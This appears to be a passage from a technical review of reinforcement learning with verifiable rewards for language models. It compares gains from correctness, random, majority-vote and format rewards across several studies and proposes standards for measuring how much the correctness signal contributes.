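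Mao and colleagues took 37 of these checkpoints and trained each one for 500 steps on arithmetic word problems that a program generated from templates. They repeated each run with different random seeds, four times with the correctness reward and eight times with coin flips. The table shows the average final accuracy for six checkpoints, with the range over seeds in brackets:

| Checkpoint (tokens seen) | Before | Correctness | Random |
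|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 34 billion | 0.5% | 0.9% (0–2.0) | 1.0% (0–2.0) |
| Pretraining, 462 billion | 3.5% | 5.3% (3.5–8.5) | 3.0% (0–4.5) |
| Pretraining, 839 billion | 3.5% | 31.1% (16.5–55.0) | 3.0% (1.5–4.0) |
| End of pretraining, 3,896 billion | 2.5% | 82.0% (61.5–90.5) | 6.8% (2.0–13.0) |
| Mid-training, 5 billion more | 13.5% | 99.4% (98.5–100) | 40.3% (2.5–77.5) |
| Mid-training, 50 billion more | 20.5% | 99.4% (99.0–100) | 13.8% (0–23.5) |

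Early in pretraining, neither reward helps. Later the correctness reward works but the random one doesn't, and in mid-training random rewards sometimes work too.

The second and third rows show that starting accuracy alone doesn't predict what training can achieve. Both checkpoints start at 3.5%, but their best runs with the correctness reward reach 8.5% and 55.0%. The gap isn't just due to a lucky seed, since the worst run from the later checkpoint beats the best run from the earlier one.

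One possible reason is that models with the same accuracy can have different chances of success on each problem. If a model has a 3.5% chance on every problem, about 13% of groups of 4 rollouts contain at least one right answer, which a correctness reward can reinforce. If the model always solves 3.5% of problems and never solves the rest, all rollouts in each group get the same reward and the model learns nothing. Mao and colleagues matched the checkpoints only on their greedy-decoding scores, so the later one could have had a higher pass@k. The result is therefore compatible with Wu and colleagues' measure of fit.

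Mid-training probably improved OLMo-2's fit to this task directly, because it included GSM8K's training set and problems in the same style. Fit also developed at different times for different tasks. After 462 billion tokens, correctness training barely helped with arithmetic but raised accuracy from 3.0% to about 97% on questions that required looking up invented facts in the prompt.

### The spread between random-reward runs

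The claim that random rewards work in mid-training is based mainly on the best runs. The average gain exceeded 10 points at only 3 of the 12 mid-training checkpoints, and at another, accuracy fell by an average of 11.8 points. Of the 96 random-reward runs from these checkpoints, 35 reached 50% accuracy at some evaluation, but only 15 were still at or above 50% at the end.

Picking the best of eight runs also uses the correct answers, even if training doesn't. Mao and colleagues calculate that the choice conveys at most 3 bits of information ($\log_2 8$), but note that one bit can be enough to choose between a perfect model and a useless one. Runs trained with correctness rewards can vary a lot too. Of four runs from one mid-training checkpoint, three finished between 22.5% and 26.5% and the fourth at 90.5%.

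Of the 15 random runs that finished above 50%, 11 did not learn the requested answer format. The prompt asked for a separate line with four hash signs and the final number, and these 11 runs scored zero under a grader that required it. Six of them never used an answer marker, and the other five used one in 40% to 100% of their responses but not in the required form.

Random rewards could improve a model even when the training questions were meaningless. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens, kept the instruction to solve a math problem, and trained the last mid-training checkpoint with random rewards. One run rose from about 20% to 68.5%, although the average over 32 runs fell slightly. When they also removed the instruction, no run gained or lost more than 10 points. The random tokens differed slightly between the two conditions, but the result suggests that the instruction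 is enough to bring out behavior that random updates can strengthen or destroy.

Clipping doesn't seem necessary for these gains. In an earlier set of runs, no token's probability moved far enough for clipping to take effect, yet 5 of 15 random-reward runs with 4 rollouts per problem gained more than 10 points.

### Identical responses and rewards

Chen and colleagues explain gains from random rewards by the quality of a model's responses. A model that is usually right has fewer wrong answers for a coin flip to reinforce. To test whether this is enough, Mao and colleagues gave two checkpoints exactly the same responses with exactly the same random rewards. One checkpoint came from the end of pretraining and the other from early mid-training. Each supplied a set of responses, and both trained on both sets, with 16 runs per combination:

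| Source of responses | Checkpoint trained | Before | Average gain (points) | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training | Pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The mid-training checkpoint gained more from either set, so the quality of the responses can't be the whole explanation. But the evidence for larger gains is weaker than the table suggests. Only one of the six tests that Mao and colleagues planned in advance remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. In that test, the mid-training checkpoint changed more when trained on the pretraining responses, counting both gains and losses.

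The starting scores are also misleading, because the pretraining checkpoint often answered the question and then made up and answered another, and the grader could take the number from the second answer. When Mao and colleagues counted only the text before the new question, this checkpoint started at 41.5%, above the mid-training checkpoint's 14.5%. Its average fell to 28.8% after training on one set of responses and 21.2% after training on the other, while the mid-training checkpoint rose to 38.4% and 39.3%.

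The two checkpoints therefore differ under this grader as well, but the pretraining checkpoint got worse rather than staying the same. If the trained models' scores stay the same, the correction also reduces the gain from correctness rewards at the end of pretraining from 79.5 points to about 40, because the starting score rises from 2.5% to 41.5%. Much of the original gain may have come from learning to stop after the answer. Rescoring the two checkpoints that started at 3.5% would show whether they had the same ability.

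### Pass@k and sound working

A correctness reward might also improve reasoning in ways that accuracy doesn't capture. The debate over this began with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that many models trained by RLVR did better than their base models with one attempt, but that the base models overtook them as k grew. They concluded that the base model already contains all the correct reasoning paths, and that RLVR only makes the model find them more often.

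In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues reply that pass@k gives base models credit for lucky answers. This is a serious problem on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 independent random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one.

They therefore used their stricter version of pass@k, which requires sound reasoning as well as a correct answer. A smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judged each solution several times, and they checked some of the hardest cases by hand. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version the DAPO team had trained with correctness rewards. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. On the stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 for up to 1,024 attempts.

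The lead on AIME 2025 is more convincing because those problems are newer than the base model. The advantage was much less clear on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, because the base model could solve most of those problems properly within a few attempts. There was no advantage on Minerva Math. Wen and colleagues suggest that its physics problems and free-form answers were too different from the training problems, which all had whole-number answers.

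They also explain how a reward for the answer alone can improve the working. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that sound working leads to the right answer, $\beta$ the chance that flawed working does, and $p$ the share of responses with sound working. In a large group, the average GRPO advantages are

$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{flawed: } \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

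where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With $p = 0.2$, $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.2$, sound working gets +1.18 on average and flawed working −0.30. Training favors sound working as long as $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, though a model with a bad habit that happens to produce right answers can violate this assumption.

But the derivation holds for any reward that sound reasoning receives more often than flawed reasoning, whether or not the reward is for correctness. A majority-vote reward will often qualify, and so will a format reward if flawed attempts are more likely to break off before the answer. With a random reward, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal and both advantages are zero. The derivation therefore explains how a correctness reward can improve reasoning, but it doesn't show that a control reward couldn't do the same.

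Wen and colleagues also repeated the DAPO training. The share of right answers with sound working rose from the start, and the stricter AIME 2024 score improved within 20 steps. Progress was slow after that. By step 180, the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those correct answers still had flawed working.

### Whether the reasoning affects the answer

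Sound working can still be irrelevant if the model has already settled on its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this by cutting the reasoning short and forcing the model to answer. Let $p_k$ be the probability it gives its eventual answer after the first $k$ of $T$ reasoning tokens. The causal importance of the reasoning is

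$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the model is already 90% sure of its answer after one token and stays 90% sure, the score is 0.

A second measure, sufficiency, tests whether someone else could follow the reasoning. GPT-4o mini receives the reasoning with the final answer removed, once with the question and once without. The reasoning counts as sufficient if the model gives the same answer both times.

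Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with correctness rewards on 40 tasks, mostly puzzles and small algorithmic problems. The causal importance of the reasoning fell on 19 tasks and its sufficiency fell on 17. On tasks where both measures ended up low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about 5 points better on average than one trained with reasoning, but on the other tasks it did 18 points worse. In an extreme case, a Llama model trained on one type of puzzle ended up writing only "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from its prompt.

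The hardest MATH problems gave the opposite result. Accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. This suggests that a correctness reward makes the reasoning matter when the model can't get the answer without it. This result also makes the findings easier to reconcile with those of Wen and colleagues, who tested competition problems.

An additional reward can help where the correctness reward falls short. When Yu and colleagues also rewarded causal importance or sufficiency, both measures generally rose and accuracy stayed about the same. But neither they nor Wen and colleagues trained a model with a control reward. Applying these measures to models trained with majority-vote and random rewards would show whether the correctness reward has an advantage that accuracy does not capture.

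### Long runs with correctness rewards

If correctness training teaches new abilities, they may take longer to appear than most experiments last. ProRL, a 2025 paper on a long correctness-reward run, suggests that earlier runs covered only one subject and stopped before the model had begun to explore. According to Wen and colleagues, ProRL reports new reasoning patterns after training but also some loss in pass@k.

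AceReason-Nemotron, another 2025 model, is better evidence against Yue and colleagues' conclusion. Its developers report statistically significant improvements in pass@k for up to 1,024 attempts. The improvement was especially persistent as attempts increased on recent LiveCodeBench problems, where a program has to pass tests and guessing rarely works. In the 2026 conference version of their paper, Wen and colleagues likewise claim that RLVR extends what models can solve in both mathematics and programming.

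As Wen and colleagues describe them, both long-run results compare a trained model with its base model, not with a model trained on a control reward. They therefore help answer whether RLVR can teach new abilities, but not how much the correctness signal contributes. Majority voting would probably do worse over such a long run, since it has tended to collapse. The effect of random rewards is harder to predict, because even in Mao and colleagues' 500-step runs, most of the models that reached 50% later fell back.

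## Calculating the share owed to correctness

If a control reward achieves part of the correctness reward's gain, the rest might seem to measure what the correctness signal is worth. Write $G$ for the gain from the correctness reward and $C$ for the gain from the control. The control then leaves this share of the gain unexplained:

$$\frac{G - C}{G}$$

Shao and colleagues compared five rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The correctness reward raised the model's MATH-500 score by 29.1 points, and the majority-vote reward raised it by 27.1. Majority voting therefore leaves 2.0 of the 29.1 points, or 7%, unexplained. The random reward raised the score by 21.4 points, which leaves 26% unexplained, and the format reward raised it by 13.8, which leaves 53%.

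The three figures use different baselines, so none of them is the single value of the correctness signal. The 7% is what a checker adds to the model's own vote, the 26% is what it adds to the update procedure, and the 53% is what it adds to a reward for filling in the box.

### How far the shares move

The shares also depend on when training stops and where the gain starts:

| Basis of the calculation | Majority-vote | Random | Format |
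|---|---|---|---|
| Step 300 | 7% | 26% | 53% |
| Step 150 | 6% | 46% | 24% |
| Gains in an earlier abstract | 8% | 26% | 43% |
| Step 300, better prompt before training | 13% | 50% | 100% |

The third row uses the gains from an earlier version of the paper's abstract, which Chandak and colleagues quote.

For the last row, the untrained model gets a prompt from the SimpleRL-Zoo project, which raises its score from 49.4% to 63.2%, the same score as the model trained for 300 steps on format. This row is based on the assumption that the better prompt doesn't help the trained models. Shao and colleagues' results give some support for this, because they also trained with the SimpleRL-Zoo prompt and reached similar final scores.

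Even the most stable column gives an imprecise estimate. If we treat the correctness and majority-vote scores as independent samples, the 95% interval for their 2.0-point difference runs from about −3 to +7 points, so the unexplained share could be anywhere from −11% to 25%. Both scores come from the same test, which should narrow the interval, but variation between training runs would widen it.

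On AIME 2024, the correctness reward raised the score by 15.3 points, and the format and random rewards each leave about 33% of that gain unexplained. The share for AIME 2025 can only be estimated roughly, because Shao and colleagues plot the correctness reward's gain but don't give the number. The other four rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The best of them would leave 55% of the correctness gain unexplained if that gain were 10 points, and 25% if it were 6. The worst would leave slightly more than 100% unexplained in either case, because it lowered the score.

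At the other extreme, the correctness reward raised OLMo2-7B's MATH-500 score by 15.5 points, from 9.0% to 24.5%, and no other reward raised it by more than 0.4 points. Each control therefore leaves at least 97% of the correctness reward's gain unexplained.

The correctness check was the same for both models, so the difference must come from what the controls could bring out in each. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had a useful habit of writing code, which OLMo2-7B lacked, and it probably had less unused ability on AIME 2025 than on MATH-500. A share of 7% or 97% therefore describes a particular combination of model, test, prompt, control and stopping point, not RLVR in general.

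### Equal gains from different changes

If the correctness run and the control run improved in different ways, the control explains less than its total gain suggests.

Shao and colleagues' counts of the problems gained by step 150 allow a rough check. They divide the problems into four groups by whether the model used code or words before and after training. In each group, the format and correctness runs are likely to have in common at most the smaller of their two net gains, with a loss counted as zero. By this estimate, they share 36 problems where the model switched from words to code, 8 where it stayed in words and 14 where it stayed in code. The total is 58 of the correctness run's 144 problems, although the format run gained 110 overall.

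| Control | Unexplained, by total gain | Unexplained, by matching groups |
|---|---|---|
| Majority-vote | 6% | 35% |
| Random | 46% | 59% |
| Format | 24% | 60% |

By this measure, the format reward does no better than the random one. The calculation is crude, because the counts are net of losses and two models can solve different problems within the same group. But it shows that models with nearly equal total scores can still differ considerably. Comparing the stored responses problem by problem would be better.

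Memory is another possible difference. A model that recalls 100 answers, perhaps through the shortcuts that Yan and colleagues describe, gets the same score on an old test as one that works out 100.

The calculation can also overstate the share owed to correctness. A control may bring about the same change as the correctness reward but more slowly, so part of the gap between them disappears with further training. The random run was still improving after step 150, so some of the 46% it left unexplained at that point was due to its slower improvement.

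### Gao's decomposition

*What Does “True Minus Random” Estimate?* (Yuze Gao, 2026) combines two controls in one calculation. (A different Gao trained models on a single problem with entropy minimization.) Yuze Gao objects to measuring what the correctness signal adds by the gap between correctness and random rewards, because a majority vote could close part of that gap without any checker.

Let $a_0$ be the accuracy of the untrained model, and let $a_R$, $a_M$ and $a_C$ be its accuracy after training with random, majority-vote and correctness rewards. Then

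$$a_C - a_0 = (a_R - a_0) + (a_M - a_R) + (a_C - a_M)$$

Gao calls the three differences on the right the null effect, elicitation and reward design. In Shao and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, the 29.1-point gain from correctness rewards splits into 21.4 points for the null effect, 5.7 for elicitation and 2.0 for reward design. Reward design therefore makes up about a quarter of the 7.7-point difference between random and correctness rewards.

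To find out how this fraction varies, Gao simulated GRPO without a language model. A single number describes each problem in the simulator, the probability that the model's most common answer is right. Gao varied this probability from 20% to 80% (all differences are in points):

| Most common answer right | Untrained accuracy | Null effect | Elicitation | Reward design | Correctness minus random | Reward design's share |
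|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16.9% | −0.3 | −7.6 | 26.9 | 19.3 | 139% |
| 35% | 30.0% | −0.2 | −5.3 | 34.8 | 29.5 | 118% |
| 50% | 44.4% | 0.0 | 7.9 | 20.7 | 28.7 | 72% |
| 65% | 59.6% | −0.2 | 17.1 | 4.8 | 21.8 | 22% |
| 80% | 76.2% | −0.2 | 11.6 | 0.7 | 12.2 | 5% |

The share owed to correctness can exceed 100% because the share owed to elicitation can be negative. In the top row, the majority vote is usually wrong, and training on it leaves the model 7.6 points below the random run. The correctness run finishes 19.3 points above the random run and therefore 26.9 points above the majority-vote run, so correctness's share is 26.9/19.3, or 139%. Elicitation's share is −7.6/19.3, or −39%.

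The general pattern makes sense, because a checker changes the rewards only where the most common answer is wrong.

A good majority vote works because it mostly rewards right answers, so the small 5% share shows that a vote can replace the checker on easy problems, not that rewarding right answers is unimportant. For the same reason, Gao's label "elicitation" for the middle difference is misleading.

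### Problems with the causal reading

The equation always holds because $a_R$ and $a_M$ cancel out. Treating reward design as a fixed effect that carries over from one model to another requires assuming additivity, meaning that the correctness signal adds the same amount however strong the model is.

Gao tested this assumption with simulations that crossed the type of reward with the strength of the model, and set a limit of 0.03 for the interaction in advance. The estimated reward effect was 0.091 and its interaction with model strength was −0.089, so the assumption clearly failed. Gao reports a ratio of 0.385 for the interaction divided by the reward effect, but that ratio is 0.98; the reported figure was divided by the effect of model strength instead. Gao accepts that a single figure therefore cannot be carried from one model to another.

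The paper also describes "re-audits" of two published results, in which elicitation accounts for 98% of the gap for a "Qwen-Math-like" model and reward design accounts for 118% for a model like OLMo or Llama. Both re-audits are further runs of the simulator and use no published scores. The most common answer was right 80% of the time in the first and 35% in the second. In Shao and colleagues' actual scores, elicitation accounts for about three quarters of the gap for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

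The larger discrepancy is in the null effect. Random rewards never changed accuracy by more than 0.3 points in the simulator, but the real Qwen run gained 21.4 points from them, almost three quarters of the total gain. The simulator represents each problem with one number, so it leaves out learning a format and choosing between code and words, which seem to matter most in that run. Chen and colleagues found that the effect of random rewards varies between real runs, and the simulator doesn't reproduce this variation either, because its null effect stays near zero.

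The simulation results are also not fully consistent. In a separate set of simulations, majority voting gained 0.6 points over random rewards when the most common answer was right 25% of the time, whereas the table shows losses of 7.6 and 5.3 points on either side of that value.

Gao did train two small language models on GSM8K with GRPO, for 80 steps, and tested them on 50 problems:

| Model | Untrained | Random | Majority-vote | Correctness |
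|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 44% | 44% | 48% | 58% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 50% | 48% | 46% | 52% |

Gao reads the gain from majority voting on Qwen and the loss on Llama as the change of sign that the simulator predicts. But each problem is worth 2 points, so Qwen solved only two more problems than in its random run, and Llama solved one fewer. The supposedly weaker Llama model also started with the higher score. In another of Gao's tests, the same Llama model gained 10.4 points on 24 GSM8K problems when it answered by majority vote without training, so its votes do not seem generally harmful.

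The decomposition is still useful for tracking where the gains come from. It requires researchers to run a majority-vote control alongside a random one, and it shows that the correctness signal can contribute a lot to the gains on one model and almost nothing on another. The percentages should come from real training runs.

### What a sound comparison needs

Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, propose a minimum standard for reporting gains from RLVR:

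- Researchers give the trained and untrained models the same number of attempts and the same sampling settings. They plot accuracy against the number of attempts and report the spread over at least three random seeds.
- With each accuracy score, they report how many questions the model left unanswered, its accuracy on the questions that both models answered, and its calibration, meaning how well its confidence matches its accuracy. If a language model grades the answers, they also check whether rewording its instructions changes the scores.
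- They check for leaked test problems by searching the training data where it is public and by asking the model to complete partial problems. At least one test must show no sign of leakage.

Scores from before and after training should be compared at the same number of attempts per problem, because extra attempts can raise the score without any gain in ability. A model with a 30% chance of solving each problem has a 76% chance of solving it at least once in four independent attempts. Comparing its pass@1 before training with its pass@4 afterward would show a gain of 46 points even if training had done nothing.

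Tu and colleagues retested published models under one set of conditions, averaging over 32 answers per problem. Open-RS3-1.5B's AIME 2024 score fell from 46.7% to 30.9%, but in 6 of their 14 comparisons the new score was higher than the published one. Inconsistent evaluation therefore adds error in both directions, though some of the differences come from papers using different metrics. They also estimate that seeds and sampling settings alone can move an AIME score by 3 to 5 points, as large as the gap between the correctness and format rewards on AIME 2024.

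Counting unanswered questions shows whether a model scores higher because its answers are more accurate or because it answers more questions. On a test of factual questions, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 unanswered, while a related model trained with reinforcement learning left 63. On the questions both answered, their accuracy was almost the same, at 17.4% and 17.1%. A version with only supervised fine-tuning left 76 unanswered, so reinforcement learning was not the main cause of the drop. On mathematics tests, the equivalent measure is the share of responses that reach a readable answer.

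In the partial-problem check, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B-Base each answered 58% to 60% of MATH-500 problems correctly when given only the first 80% of each problem, compared with at most 3.3% on AIME 2025. As a control, Tu and colleagues ran the same check on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and found no consistent advantage for Qwen. This makes it less likely that Qwen models are just good at guessing how questions end.

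This standard is for comparing a trained model with its starting point. It doesn't require control rewards, so a study could meet all of it and still not show what the correctness signal contributed. Measuring that contribution requires four more things.

A gain from training is much more convincing when it is measured against the untrained model with a good prompt rather than the default prompt. Wang and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 51.0% to 75.4% on MATH-500 by putting one worked example in the prompt, which came within about 3 points of Shao and colleagues' training run with the correctness reward. Over six benchmarks, the example raised the average from 22.4% to 37.4%, but training on a single problem with the correctness reward raised it further.

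The study also needs a format control and a majority-vote control, each trained with the same problems, rollouts and number of updates as the correctness run. The format control measures the gain from making answers readable, and the majority-vote control measures the gain from rewarding agreement among the model's own answers. A random control, if included, needs the most seeds.

Several model families are necessary because the same calculation gave 7% for one control on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and at least 97% for every control on OLMo2-7B. Each model should have its own figure, because an average would hide this difference.

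Finally, researchers should publish full training curves and compute the share at steps they chose in advance. They also need enough test problems. Measuring a 2-point gap with a standard error of 1 point, between two models that score about 77%, would take roughly 3,500 problems if the scores were independent, seven times as many as MATH-500 has. Testing both models on the same problems lowers that number, but a 30-problem test can't distinguish a control that leaves 7% unexplained from one that leaves 26%.
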